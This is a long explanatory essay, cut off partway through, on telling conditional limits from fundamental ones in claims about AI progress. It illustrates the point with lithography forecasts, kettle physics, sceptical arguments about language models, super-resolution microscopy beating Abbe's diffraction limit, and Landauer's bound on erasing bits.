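# Conditional and fundamental limits in claims about how capable AI can become

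## What a claim about a limit says

People give several reasons for claiming that artificial intelligence (AI) will hit a ceiling. Some expect the supply of human-written text, which the systems behind today's chatbots learn from, to run out. Others point to theorems of logic and computer science, to the energy that computation uses, or to the idea that a system that only copies its teachers cannot outdo them. A few such limits follow from laws of nature or from proofs, and engineering cannot remove them. Others depend on an assumption, and engineers in older fields have got past many supposed limits by finding the assumption and dropping it.

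All these claims have the form "given premises P, a quantity Q cannot pass a value B." People tend to quote the value B and forget the premises P that it depends on.

A well-documented case comes from chip-making, where optical lithography prints circuits on silicon by shining light through a patterned plate. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) follows some fifteen years of predictions about the finest detail this method could print. In the late 1970s industry experts put the limit at about 1.4 microns (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre). They used a formula from optics, closely related to Ernst Abbe's for the microscope, in which the finest detail equals a constant k times the wavelength of the light, divided by the numerical aperture of the lens (a measure of how wide a cone of light it takes in). They put in 0.24 microns for the shortest usable wavelength, 0.167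 for the aperture and 1 for k, which gives 1.44 microns.

The formula was sound, but the numbers put into it reflected the lenses, light-sensitive coatings and factory habits of around 1980. The figure for the aperture, for instance, depended on a belief that chipmakers would always want a depth of focus three times the size of the finest detail. During the 1980s lens makers reached apertures that had seemed impossible, chipmakers learned to work with a shallower focus, and new coatings helped bring k down to 0.8 in production and below 0.5 in research. By 1994 the predicted limit was about 0.2 microns. Henderson argues that years of refining one design had led the experts to mistake current performance for an absolute limit.

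### Five kinds of premise

It helps to sort premises by what it would take to get rid of them.

| Kind of premise | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Law of nature | Energy is conserved | New physics |
| Proven theorem | No program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop | Nothing, wherever the theorem's conditions hold |
| Unproven conjecture | Certain problems have no fast algorithm | Somebody finds the algorithm |
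| Fixed design or method | The lens has this aperture | A different design |
| Supply or trend | There is this much text, or this much money | More of it, or a substitute |

A limit is *fundamental* when all its premises are laws of nature or proven theorems that apply to any system doing the task. It is *conditional* when at least one premise is a conjecture that could be false or a design choice that could be changed. A conditional limit can still hold for decades if nobody finds a way to avoid that premise, or if doing so is impractical.

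Even a "fundamental" limit makes something impossible only to the best of our current knowledge. In *At the Frontier of Knowledge*, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder (2010) points out that a proof concerns mathematical objects, and that nobody can verify beyond doubt that those objects match the world. "No proof is ever better than its assumptions," she writes. This reservation is mild when the premise is the conservation of energy. Her more useful point is that long, unsuccessful effort does not by itself establish a limit, though people also call things impossible for that reason.

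The difficulty with theorems is usually in their conditions. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) collects more than forty impossibility results that bear on AI and marks which of them have proofs. Several of the proven results hold only under certain conditions. For example, a law about how complex a controller must be assumes perfect information and infinite speed, and a proof that AI is uncontrollable covers only "degenerate conditions". A theorem stays true, but the claim that it applies to a particular machine is a separate premise, often about the machine's design.

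An impossibility proof may also depend on an assumption that nobody wrote down. In 1967 the physicists Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that the symmetries of space and time and the internal symmetries of particles can combine only in a trivial way. They listed five conditions, and their theorem stopped much of the research on combining the two. By 1974 three groups had combined them in a nontrivial way, in what physicists now call supersymmetry, which may or may not describe nature. Dardashti's *No-Go Theorems* (2021) recounts that the groups used a more general kind of algebra than the one Coleman and Mandula had taken for granted. Mathematicians had introduced that algebra in the mid-1950s. None of the groups had set out to get around the theorem, and their original papers did not mention it. Dardashti concludes that an impossibility proof shows only that a set of assumptions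 conflicts with a goal, so researchers still have to decide which of them to give up.

### Five questions and a kettle

Five questions bring all this out in a particular case:

1. Which quantity does the derivation bound?
2. What are the premises, including the unstated ones?
3. Of what kind is each premise?
4. How far are present systems from the bound?
5. How does the bounded quantity relate to the capability that people care about?

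The claim that an electric kettle in an American kitchen cannot boil a litre of water in under four minutes sets a limit on time. Explain That Stuff's *Electric kettles* supplies most of the arithmetic. Warming a gram of water by one degree Celsius takes 4.2 joules, so heating a litre from 10 °C to 100 °C takes 4.2 × 1,000 × 90 = 378,000 joules. An American kettle on an ordinary 120-volt socket draws about 1,500 watts, or 1,500 joules a second, so it needs about 252 seconds, just over four minutes. Of the premises, the conservation of energy is a law of nature and the heat capacity of water is a fact of nature, but the 1,500 watts is a design choice, so the four-minute limit is conditional.

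Hackaday's *Using a Level 2 Charger to Work Around Slow 120 VAC Kettles* (2025) describes a test without that premise, in which the maker of the YouTube channel Technology Connections ran a British kettle from an American car charger. It boiled in under two minutes, while two American kettles on their usual supply took nearly five. He then gave the American kettles roughly double their voltage, which quadruples the power of a heating element, and they boiled in 55 seconds. Only one of them survived repeated runs, so the next limit after the socket was how much power the kettle itself could withstand.

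A 3,000-watt kettle needs at least 126 seconds to bring the same litre to the boil. *How we test kettles*, a British consumer guide from Which?, reports that the fastest models take 138 seconds. If those models draw 3,000 watts and start with water that cold, they are within about a tenth of the best possible time.

The 378,000 joules needed to heat a litre of water remain a fundamental limit, but a person in a kitchen usually wants only a cup of tea. A quarter of a litre needs a quarter of the energy, which a 3,000-watt element delivers in about 30 seconds, an eighth of the original time.

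### Tight and loose bounds

A bound is *tight* if something achievable comes close to it, as the kettle does, and *loose* if it lies far from anything achievable. In *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, Markov (2014) examined how tight the known limits on computers are, from chip manufacturing to the theory of algorithms, and found that "reasonably tight limits are rare".

Markov's figures for Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, show how loose a bound can be. Seth Lloyd calculated from basic physics that the trend could continue for 150 years, and Lawrence Krauss calculated 600. The semiconductor industry's consensus was 10 to 20 years, based on technology and cost. Markov judged the physical bounds too loose to limit any practical computer.

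One of the tighter bounds on parallel computing is that N processors can be at most N times faster than one. Suppose that a program on N processors runs K times faster than the best possible program on one processor. A single processor can simulate all N by giving each a slice of its time, which slows the work about N-fold. The simulation would then run K/N times as fast as the best single-processor program. Since it can't be faster than the best, K cannot exceed N. For small N, real machines come close to this bound and sometimes slightly exceed it, because N processors also bring more cache (the fast memory beside a processor), which the derivation leaves out.

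Markov's survey suggests that nearer limits are less secure. Engineers can often get round the limits they run into, while the limits on energy that follow from first principles are secure but very far off. A claim that AI will soon stop improving needs a limit that is both near and secure. It is easy to support such a claim with one limit that is near and another that is secure, without noticing that they are different limits.

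### Some vocabulary

Most current claims about the limits of AI concern language models. A *language model* is a neural network (a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings) that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token. A *token* is a unit of text, roughly a short word or part of a word. The model writes an answer by producing one token, adding it to the input, and repeating the process.

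In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. Its *loss* is its average error, usually measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss is better, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. *Reinforcement learning* trains the model on scores for the outcomes of its own attempts. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) gives the example of r1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. He explains that DeepSeek took an earlier model, set it hard problems, and trained it to do more of whatever it had done when it got the answer right. Developers measure training computation in *FLOP*, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal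 numbers, such as a multiplication.

Computer scientists describe a method's running time by how it grows with the size n of the input. If the number of steps grows as n squared, doubling the input quadruples the work. If it grows as 2 to the power n, adding a single item doubles the work. At n = 100, n squared is 10,000 steps and 2 to the power n is about 10^30. Growth as a fixed power of n is *polynomial*, and a problem is *intractable* if no polynomial-time method solves it. The best-known conjecture here, the unproved P ≠ NP, is that for some problems checking an answer is fast but no method of finding one is. Claims about running time normally concern the worst possible input, which may be rare. The simplex algorithm, a standard tool for allocating resources, takes exponential time on a few inputs, and Markov notes that tiny changes to those inputs make it fast again.

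### What sceptics of language models claim

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) groups the arguments that language models will never produce language at a human level under five main headings.

| Heading | Claim about human-level language | An argument of this type |
|---|---|---|
| Uncomputable | No standard computer can produce it | Roger Penrose's, from Gödel's incompleteness theorems |
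| Intractable | A computer could in principle, but the work grows too fast | Jerry Fodor's, from the difficulty of working out what a change leaves unaffected |
| Unlearnable | Language models cannot learn it from a feasible amount of data | Yann LeCun's, that it takes a model of the world |
| Not representable | Language models have no capacity for it | The "stochastic parrots" comparison with simple statistics of word sequences |
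| Category error | Producing it is not a computation at all | Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's, that text alone cannot teach meaning |

Under the first two headings, Guerzhoy also separates claims that a task is uncomputable or intractable, which need a proof, from arguments that it *may* be, which are conjectures.

The headings correspond fairly well to the kinds of premise. A proof that human-level language is uncomputable would establish a fundamental limit on every digital computer. Arguments about learning and representation concern one design and the data it receives, so they give conditional limits. A category-error argument doesn't bound any quantity, so it makes no sense to ask how close present systems have come to a limit.

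Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many of the arguments are about learnability, including some that look stronger at first. He reasons that neural networks can in theory represent a very wide range of mechanisms, so the remaining question is whether training will find them. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) supports this with a proof that even a model with random, untrained settings can carry out any computation a computer can, by repeatedly appending each output to its input. If so, a lack of raw capacity is unlikely to be what limits these models.

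Claims about what a model can learn can also be tested. In 2020 Bender and Koller saw GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, fail to complete "Three plus five equals", and argued that no model trained purely on text could do the task. GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, could do such sums within the year. Guerzhoy says this could mean either that increasing scale still brought improvements or that something like a model of the world can be learned from text after all.

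He also picks out an in-between class. Some arguments sound like remarks about the systems of the day, yet if they were correct they would establish a fundamental limit that nobody has shown to exist. "Language models won't manage this, because the problem is intractable" is a natural example. It appears to be about language models, but intractability covers every ordinary computer, so the speaker has taken on a much larger burden than the sentence suggests. (Iris van Rooij and colleagues did publish a proof in 2024 that human-like AI is unlearnable, though Guerzhoy replies that it proves a different claim.)

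His discussion of P ≠ NP shows how large the burden is. Suppose that producing creatures with human-level language is intractable if P ≠ NP. The Earth is a physical system and it produced such creatures, so either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. A sceptic who believes that physical processes made us therefore begs the question by simply assuming P ≠ NP in this argument.

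I doubt the dilemma is quite that sharp.

Intractability describes how fast the computation needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets larger. Evolution solved its problem at one size, with billions of years and a planet's worth of parallel trials. Even if the computation needed grows exponentially, it could have been feasible at that size without contradicting physics or P ≠ NP. But this reply does not help the sceptic much, because if evolution could manage the computation at human size, the growth rate alone does not show that engineers cannot.

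### The case for wide error bars

Carlini concludes from the lack of proofs that it is a mistake to rule out either large or small advances. Writing in March 2025, a week before he joined the AI company Anthropic, he said he would not be surprised if language models outdid human experts at most economically useful cognitive tasks within three to five years. He also said he would not be surprised if five years brought only cheaper and somewhat better versions of existing models.

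His argument starts from a comparison that sceptics like. Taller and taller towers get you closer to the moon, and a hot-air balloon gets you closer still, but neither will ever arrive. Perhaps language models are a balloon. Carlini's answer is that physical laws explain why balloons cannot reach the moon, and nobody has produced such a law for language models. What people offer instead are lines that they expect the models never to cross, and he lists several that the models had already partly crossed:

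- Language models cannot generalise from a few examples. OpenAI's o3 had solved puzzles in the ARC-AGI test from fewer than four examples each, at great expense.
- They cannot do better than their training data. Models trained on the chess games of weak players had come to play at a higher level than any game they had seen.
- They can reason only a fixed number of steps ahead. A model does a fixed amount of computation per token, but it can write out thousands of tokens of working before it answers.

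The only limit he thought might hold was that language models cannot generate new knowledge, but he found this hard to state formally because "new" so often means an old idea applied to a different problem. Around 2021, he himself was fairly sure that training on next-token prediction would never produce coherent answers longer than a few paragraphs. He advises anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to write down a specific one in advance and change their mind if a model exceeds it.

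All this weakens confident claims that AI will hit a ceiling, but it gives much less support to the claim that growth will continue. The absence of a known law is not evidence that no bound exists. Carlini agrees, and still expects something to get in the way of exponential improvement, though he has no idea what. He is also unsure who has the burden of proof. Someone who promises a machine that can do anything a human can do should show that it is possible, but once a trend has held across six orders of magnitude, perhaps the person who expects it to break within the next three should explain why.

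His two historical examples support opposite conclusions. Physics did rule out a computer with a million vacuum tubes per square inch, but that limit was on the density of tubes, which transistors made irrelevant to computing. Spaceflight met no new physical limit after the moon landings, but it lost funding. NASA's share of the US federal budget grew about fortyfold in the seven years after 1958, then halved within five more and never recovered. The optimists had relied on a premise about supply, that the funding would continue, and it failed. Carlini thought progress in language models might slow for the same reason if investors lost patience. He took the modest gains of GPT-4.5, then OpenAI's latest model, as a possible early sign, though much stronger models have followed.

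He estimated that if a sceptic drew up a set of tasks that were trivial for people but that supposedly no model could solve in the near future, models would have about a 70% chance of solving them within a year or two.

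## The diffraction limit of the light microscope

Carlini asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to write down a specific one in advance. The German physicist Ernst Abbe did so in 1873, when he wrote that no future improvement would let a light microscope distinguish details noticeably finer than half the wavelength of blue light, or roughly 200 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). An *E. coli* bacterium is about 1,000 nanometres long, so its outline is visible. Viruses, at 30 to 150 nanometres, and most of the protein machinery inside a cell are smaller than the limit.

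Abbe's figure held for more than a century for microscopes that used lenses and visible light. Between 1994 and 2006, physicists worked out how to see details ten times finer through ordinary lenses, although they found no error in his optics.

### Abbe's derivation

Light is a wave and spreads out, or diffracts, when it passes through fine structure. Abbe treated the specimen as a collection of gratings, which are rows of evenly spaced lines, and asked how fine a grating a microscope can show. The argument has five steps.

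1. Shine light of wavelength λ straight at a grating whose lines are a distance d apart. Waves from neighbouring lines reinforce each other only in directions where their paths differ by a whole number of wavelengths. One beam goes straight on, and the next leaves at an angle θ, where sin θ = λ/d. The finer the grating, the wider the angle.
2. The straight beam looks the same whatever the spacing. To form an image of the lines, the lens has to catch at least two of the beams, as WikiLectures' *Abbe’s theory* explains.
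3. A lens catches light only up to some half-angle α. The side beam therefore gets in only if λ/d is no larger than sin α, which means that d must be at least λ/sin α.
4. Tilting the illumination helps. If the straight beam enters at one edge of the lens, the side beam can enter at the opposite edge, and the finest visible spacing halves to λ/(2 sin α).
5. A drop of oil between specimen and lens shortens the wavelength by a factor n, the oil's refractive index. Microscopists call n sin α the numerical aperture, NA, so the limit becomes d = λ/(2NA).

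For green light of 550 nanometres and an NA of 1.4, which is about as good as lenses get, d is 550/2.8, or 196 nanometres. Even a perfect oil lens would only reduce d to about 183 nanometres, because a sine cannot exceed 1 and the refractive index of immersion oil is about 1.5.

Abbe's 56-page article contained no formulas in mathematical notation, according to the historical review *Recognizing the diffraction limit*. He described the formula for the diffraction limit in words, and Hermann von Helmholtz published the mathematics a year later.

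The same physics limits how tightly a lens can focus a beam. The smallest spot is about 200 nanometres wide and 500 long, and a single glowing molecule appears in the image as a blur of about that width. Two molecules closer together than this merge into one blur.

### What the derivation leaves out

The behaviour of light waves is a law of nature. To get from there to "no light microscope can show details finer than 196 nanometres", one needs five more premises:

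1. The microscope collects light far from the sample, many wavelengths away.
2. The illumination is even.
3. Each part of the sample gives off light in proportion to the light it receives.
4. All the molecules that can glow do so at once.
5. The observer knows nothing about the sample beforehand.

All five concern the equipment, the sample or the observer, and a different design could avoid any of them, so the limit is conditional.

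Abbe left room for exceptions to his diffraction limit. In 1873 he wrote that the microscope's capability was exhausted unless someone brought in something his theory did not cover. In 1880 he added that the theory did not cover objects that shine by their own light, but that this made no practical difference while there were "no microscopic fireflies".

He was wrong about why fireflies would matter, because diffraction blurs a glowing object just as it blurs an illuminated one. Lord Rayleigh analysed both cases in 1896. But three of the four methods below do rely on something like fireflies. Biologists attach fluorescent molecules, which absorb light of one colour and give it off at a slightly longer wavelength, to the proteins they want to see. These molecules turned out to be useful because an experimenter can control when they glow.

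### Four ways past the limit

*Near-field scanning* drops the first premise. In step 1, a grating finer than the wavelength would need a sine greater than 1, so no side beam leaves it. The fine detail remains in a wave that stays at the surface and fades within a fraction of a wavelength. A near-field microscope uses such waves by holding a tiny aperture, usually the tip of a tapered glass fibre, almost against the sample. The idea dates from 1928. By 1992 Eric Betzig and Jay Trautman had confined the light to within 20 nanometres, a tenth of Abbe's limit, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Super-resolved fluorescence microscopy* (2014). However, the method images only surfaces, and biologists mostly want to look inside cells.

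*Structured illumination* drops the second premise. The microscope projects fine stripes of light onto the sample, and where the stripes overlap with fine detail they produce broader bands, like the moiré pattern of two overlapping combs. The lens can resolve these bands, and a computer reconstructs the detail from them. But a lens also projects the stripes, so Abbe's limit applies to them too, and resolution improves by at most a factor of two, to about 98 nanometres. This factor-of-two limit depends on the third premise, which fails in very strong light. The molecules saturate and cannot glow any brighter, so the pattern of fluorescence becomes sharper than the pattern of light. Mats Gustafsson demonstrated this version in 2005, and in theory its resolution has no limit.

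*Stimulated emission depletion* (STED), which Stefan Hell and Jan Wichmann proposed in 1994, drops both the third and fourth premises. One laser excites the molecules in a spot about 200 nanometres wide. A second beam, of longer wavelength and shaped like a doughnut, forces the molecules under the ring back to their dark state before they can glow. Diffraction blurs the doughnut too, but above a threshold intensity Iₛ it switches off practically every molecule. Turning up the second beam therefore pushes the dark zone inwards until only a small patch in the middle still glows, and the microscope scans this patch across the sample. *High-Resolution 3D Light Microscopy with STED and RESOLFT* (Sahl and Hell, 2019) gives the patch's width as d/√(1 + I/Iₛ), where d is Abbe's limit and I is the intensity at the crest of the ring. If d is 196 nanometres and I is 100 times Iₛ, the patch is about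 19.5 nanometres wide. Halving that width takes about four times the intensity.

*Single-molecule localization* drops the fourth and fifth. If the observer knows that a blur comes from one molecule, the molecule must sit at the centre of the blur, and averaging over many photons finds the centre precisely. The error is about d/√N for N photons, which gives 20 nanometres for 100 photons and 2 for 10,000. This works only if the glowing molecules are more than 200 nanometres apart, but a detailed picture needs them packed closely. Betzig solved this by imaging a few molecules at a time. A weak flash of light activates a random few, the microscope locates them, and a stronger beam bleaches them permanently. The cycle repeats many times, and a computer combines the positions into one image. Betzig and his colleagues published images with a resolution of 10 nanometres in 2006.

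By 2019 STED microscopes could usually resolve details of 20 to 40 nanometres in cells. The record was 2.4 nanometres, for glowing defects in diamond, using light with a wavelength of 775 nanometres. Biologists used STED to see the eight-part structure of the pores in a cell's nucleus. They also found that HIV particles ready to infect a cell carry their envelope protein gathered in one place. An ordinary light microscope shows this protein only as a blur larger than the virus.

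### Two stars that nobody can switch off

Switching doesn't help astronomers, who cannot turn off one star of a close pair to measure the other. Their problem is usually described using a criterion that Rayleigh published in 1874, which counts two points as resolved if the peak of one blur falls on or beyond the first dark ring of the other. The criterion is partly a convention about human eyesight. In 1904 Arthur Schuster called it arbitrary and proposed twice the distance, and in 1916 Sparrow proposed a shorter one, at which the dip between the two peaks just disappears.

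Later researchers asked instead how precisely one can estimate the separation of two sources from a given number of photons. With a camera, the information each photon carries about the separation falls to zero as the sources move together, so the error grows without bound. This result comes from the Cramér–Rao bound, a statistical theorem that gives the smallest possible error for a given kind of measurement, so it seemed to prove that the separation of very close sources could not be measured accurately.

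The earlier proof applied only to cameras. Tsang, Nair and Lu (2015), in *Quantum Theory of Superresolution for Two Incoherent Optical Point Sources*, calculated the corresponding bound for every measurement that quantum mechanics allows. For two sources that emit light independently, as stars and fluorescent molecules do, the available information about their separation stays the same however close they are. A camera discards most of this information because it records only where each photon lands.

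They also proposed a measurement that keeps it. The instrument sorts the incoming light by the shape of its wave before counting photons. A single source exactly in the centre would put all its light into the simplest, symmetrical shape. Two sources slightly to either side put a little of their light into the other shapes, and the number of photons counted there shows how far apart the sources are.

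For 550-nanometre light, an NA of 1.4, two sources 20 nanometres apart and 10,000 photons, their formulas give an average of about 64 photons arriving outside the simplest shape. That count fluctuates by about 8, which means an error of about 1.25 nanometres in the separation. A camera would get roughly a twentieth of the information from the same photons, and its error would be more than 5 nanometres.

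The result assumes the observer knows that there are exactly two sources and where their midpoint is, though a camera can find the midpoint easily. The method measures only the distance between the sources, and imaging an unknown object would take much more. If the two sources emit waves in step with each other, the loss of information is still fundamental. Nonetheless, several groups had reported experiments based on the idea by the time the final version of the paper appeared in 2016.

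### What still holds

Accounts of these methods disagree about whether they removed Abbe's limit. The Academy holds that STED did, because the new formula puts no limit on how much a stronger beam can improve the resolution. Physics Today's *Chemistry Nobel honors developers of superresolution microscopy* (2014) says that the limit "still holds" and that the prizewinners got around it.

The two refer to different quantities. Physics Today means the size of a focused spot of light, which no far-field method has made smaller. Both beams in a STED microscope are as wide as Abbe's theory predicts, and every molecule in a localization image is first recorded as a blur of the usual size. The Academy means the distance at which a microscope can tell two things apart. For a century the two quantities were practically equal, so few people had reason to distinguish them.

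Attempts to overcome the limit by changing the wave optics itself failed. In 1952 Toraldo di Francia showed how to sharpen the centre of a focused spot, but the narrower the centre, the more light goes into the rings around it. In 1978 Christoph Cremer and a co-author suggested a hologram that would focus light to an almost unlimitedly sharp point. Hell recalls in *Biographical* that he saw at once that this conflicted with the laws governing how light travels. His first invention, a microscope with two facing lenses, made the spot three to four times shorter along its axis but stayed within the diffraction limit.

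The need for many photons also remains a constraint. A single photon can land anywhere in the blur, so it gives little information about where it came from, and finding a precise position requires many. In localization, the number of photons is the N under the square root. Sahl and Hell point out that I/Is plays a similar part in STED, because it measures how many photons act on a molecule. Strong beams can damage living tissue, and most dyes bleach after giving off a finite amount of light.

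The precision gained from each photon does depend on the microscope's design. A newer method, MINFLUX, moves a doughnut-shaped beam to find where a molecule stops glowing, which happens when the beam's dark centre is on the molecule. Once the search has narrowed to about 50 nanometres, 100 detected photons can fix the molecule's position to 1.3 nanometres, compared with about 20 nanometres for a camera detecting the same number. At that scale the resolution is close to the size of the molecule, so finer resolution would not separate any more molecules.

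### Printing chips below the limit

The same formula applies to optical lithography. Markov gives the example of the argon-fluoride laser, which has a wavelength of 193 nanometres. At an NA of 1.4, Abbe's limit is 69 nanometres, so by Markov's reckoning these lasers should not have been able to print transistors with 65-nanometre features. Manufacturers later used them to make the generations of chips known as 45-nanometre to 14-nanometre.

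Part of the solution was to light the patterned plate, or mask, unevenly. Another part was to change the pattern itself. Chipmakers, unlike microscopists, know exactly what the image should be, so they can calculate the blur in advance and move the mask's edges to compensate, sometimes until the original drawing is no longer recognisable.

The example is less dramatic than it sounds. "14-nanometre" is the name of a generation of chips, and the lines on them are wider than that. More importantly, Abbe's formula limits the distance from one line to the next, and the line itself can take up half of that distance or less. Lines that repeat every 69 nanometres can therefore be about 34 nanometres wide. The same limit means that the constant k in the forecasts Henderson studied cannot go below 0.25 for lines and gaps of equal width printed in one exposure. The experts of the late 1970s had set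 k at 1. Much of the progress since then therefore took place above the real limit.

Going beyond this limit takes more than one exposure. In multiple patterning, chipmakers print some of the lines first and fill in the ones between them later. Markov expected this technique to help the industry get past the 10-nanometre generation. Betzig's method similarly imaged molecules at different times when they were too close together to distinguish at once.

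Markov's summary table lists Abbe's limit as fundamental, although he remarks when discussing lithography that "some limits are formulated to be broken". The limit is fundamental for focused light, but the pattern on the chip also depends on many other things.

### Why it took more than a century

Abbe's derivation was correct, but people read too much into it. Textbooks and a stone memorial in Jena, where he worked, gave his formula without his exceptions. The Academy suggests that the limit may even have led biologists to think of bacteria as primitive organisms with little internal structure, because bacteria are only a few times larger than the smallest visible detail.

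Reading Abbe's limit as a limit on all light microscopes was understandable. Without lasers or switchable dyes, the narrow claim about lenses and the broad claim about microscopes led to the same predictions. A claim in 1900 that no microscope with lenses and visible light would show the details of a virus would have held for about a hundred years. Good lenses also came close to Abbe's bound, at about 200 nanometres, and then stopped improving, which must have looked like a fundamental limit to the people using them.

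Classifying the limit as conditional would have told a scientist in 1900 that it might fall. It would have given no hint of when.

The limit held back some researchers for longer than others. By the 1930s, electron microscopes were showing finer detail than light microscopes could, because electrons have a far shorter wavelength than light. But they need thin samples in a vacuum, so they helped people who studied metals or dead tissue and were little help to anyone who wanted to watch a living cell.

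The biologists were waiting partly for an idea. Hell began looking for one as a doctoral student in the late 1980s, mainly because optical microscopy bored him and the diffraction limit seemed the only interesting problem left in it. He reasoned that twentieth-century physics had discovered so many phenomena that at least one of them ought to help. This was a hunch and could easily have come to nothing, but he searched his textbooks, including the ones on nuclear physics, and eventually found stimulated emission in a book on quantum optics. A European agency rejected his funding proposal in 1995, and in *Autobiography Stefan Hell* he describes licensing his patent on the two-lens microscope to a Finnish company for 100,000 dollars of research money. The first STED images followed in 1999.

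Betzig published the principle of localization in 1995, but he planned to tell molecules apart by their colour, which did not work well enough. Two years later W. E. Moerner's laboratory found that a fluorescent protein that had gone dark would light up again under light of another colour. Betzig, who had left academic science, heard about switchable proteins only in 2005. He and Harald Hess, both unemployed, built the microscope in Hess's living room and had their main results within six months. Two other groups published nearly the same method before the end of 2006.

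So it is easy to exaggerate the importance of a single insight. STED might well have come much later without Hell, but three groups arrived at localization in the same year, which suggests that somebody was going to do it once the proteins were available. In that case the missing ingredient was a material that came from people who were not trying to improve microscopes.

### Remembered because it fell

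People tell this story because the limit was broken, and three of those responsible won a Nobel Prize. Limits that nobody has got past rarely make good stories, so a collection of famous broken limits gives no estimate of how often limits break.

The objection is correct, and it rules out the common argument that some other limit will be overcome because people also called the diffraction limit unbreakable. In his *Banquet speech* (2014) at the Nobel ceremony, Hell called for a culture that addresses problems "deemed impossible to solve". That may be good advice for a society that can tolerate many failed attempts, but it comes from someone whose own attempt succeeded.

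To estimate how often claimed limits hold, someone would have to select limits that people had claimed by a certain date, without regard to what happened next, and count how many still stood decades later. The result would still depend on how each limit was described. Abbe's limit would count as broken if it were listed as "resolution of a light microscope", but as intact if it were listed as "width of a focused spot".

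The case shows that a limit can be passed even if its derivation is correct and attempts to pass it have failed for a century. One example is enough to show this, however it was selected. Cremer's hologram failed because it needed light to break the laws of wave optics, and Hell could dismiss it by reasoning alone. STED needed only molecules that respond to light in a particular way, and physicists already knew that molecules did this. Hell and Wichmann could therefore work out on paper in 1994 that STED should work, five years before anyone demonstrated it with a microscope.

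## The minimum energy for erasing a bit

Abbe's limit depended partly on how people built microscopes. The best-known energy limit on computing starts from the second law of thermodynamics, which says that the total entropy of an isolated system (roughly, its disorder) does not fall on average. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, used this law to show that a machine gives off a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a bit of information. Because energy supplies are finite, his result limits how much computing, and therefore how much AI, is possible on machines that erase bits, as today's computers do all the time.

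### One particle and two wells

The derivation uses a memory made of one particle and two wells separated by a barrier. The particle represents 0 when it is in the left well and 1 when it is in the right well. If both positions are equally likely, the memory's entropy is k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and 2 is the number of possible states.

Erasing the bit means bringing the particle to the left well wherever it started. Afterwards only one state is possible, so the entropy is k ln 1, which is zero. The memory has lost k ln 2 of entropy, and by the second law its surroundings must gain at least as much. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q. So Q/T must be at least k ln 2, which gives Landauer's bound:

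Q ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, the minimum is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Bringing a litre of water to the boil takes 378,000 joules, enough for about 1.3 × 10^26 erasures at that minimum.

Anyone who could erase a bit using less than kT ln 2 of energy could build a perpetual-motion machine. Suppose you know which half of a box a single gas molecule is in. You can slide a piston into the empty half and let the molecule push it back, which turns kT ln 2 of the room's heat into work. To do it again, you have to record where the molecule is now, and eventually you have to clear the record. If clearing each bit took less than kT ln 2, every round would produce net work, and the machine would run forever on the room's heat.

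### The bead in the laser trap

*Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes in full the 2012 experiment that first tested the bound on a real one-bit memory. The experiment used a glassy bead two thousandths of a millimetre across, floating in water. A laser beam attracted the bead and jumped between two spots 10,000 times a second, so the bead behaved as if there were two wells. Making the laser brighter raised the barrier between them.

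At full brightness the barrier was more than 8 kT high, and the bead would have taken about 3,000 seconds to cross it by chance. To erase the bit, the team dimmed the laser until the barrier was about 2.2 kT, moved the container so that the water dragged the bead towards the left well, and then raised the barrier again. They tracked the bead with a camera and calculated the heat from its path and the drag force. They repeated each version of the procedure a few hundred times.

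Slower erasures gave off less heat. The team's fitted curve gives about 2.3 kT for a 5-second drag and a little under 1 kT for a 30-second one. Extrapolating the measurements to infinitely slow erasure gives 0.72 kT, close to the predicted 0.69 kT. The bound applies only to the average, and in some runs the bead gave off less heat than the bound, or even absorbed heat, because random knocks from water molecules pushed it the right way.

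The average covered only runs in which the bead ended up in the correct well, usually at least 95% of them. It also left out the heat from changing the barrier, which was about a tenth of the bound in simulations. Neither omission changes the result much. A bead can come close to the bound when erasing each bit takes half a minute, but a transistor switches in about a ten-billionth of a second. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (Hong, 2014) extended the test to tiny magnets, which are closer to a practical memory.

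### What the bound assumes

The second law is a law of nature, but the figure of 2.9 × 10^-21 joules also depends on other premises, including that the two wells are the same size. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, a review from 2025, describes an experiment with unequal wells in which erasing a bit took less than kT ln 2 on average. This is consistent with the second law because a particle that moves to a roomier well gains some entropy, so the memory as a whole loses less than k ln 2 of entropy.

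The bound also depends on temperature, and at 4 kelvin it is 1/75 of its value at 300 kelvin. But a refrigerator needs at least 74 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4 kelvin to a room at 300 kelvin, so even an ideal refrigerator would use up the whole saving. Operating at a lower temperature reduces the total energy only if the surroundings are already cold, as in deep space.

For computing, the most important premise is that a computer has to erase bits at all. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) reports an experiment in which researchers moved electric charge through a resistor without erasing any information, and lost much less energy than kT ln 2. So handling a bit can dissipate less energy than the bound. Whether a whole computation can avoid erasure is a question about logic.

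### Computing without erasing

Ordinary chips discard information at almost every step. An AND gate, for example, takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. If all four pairs are equally likely, the gate loses about 1.2 bits on average.

In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that no computation needs to do this. *The Fundamental Physical Limits of Computation* (Bennett and Landauer, 1985) explains the idea with the Fredkin gate, which has three inputs and three outputs. The first input always passes through unchanged. The other two also pass through unchanged if the first is 0, but swap places if it is 1. Applying the gate a second time restores the original inputs.

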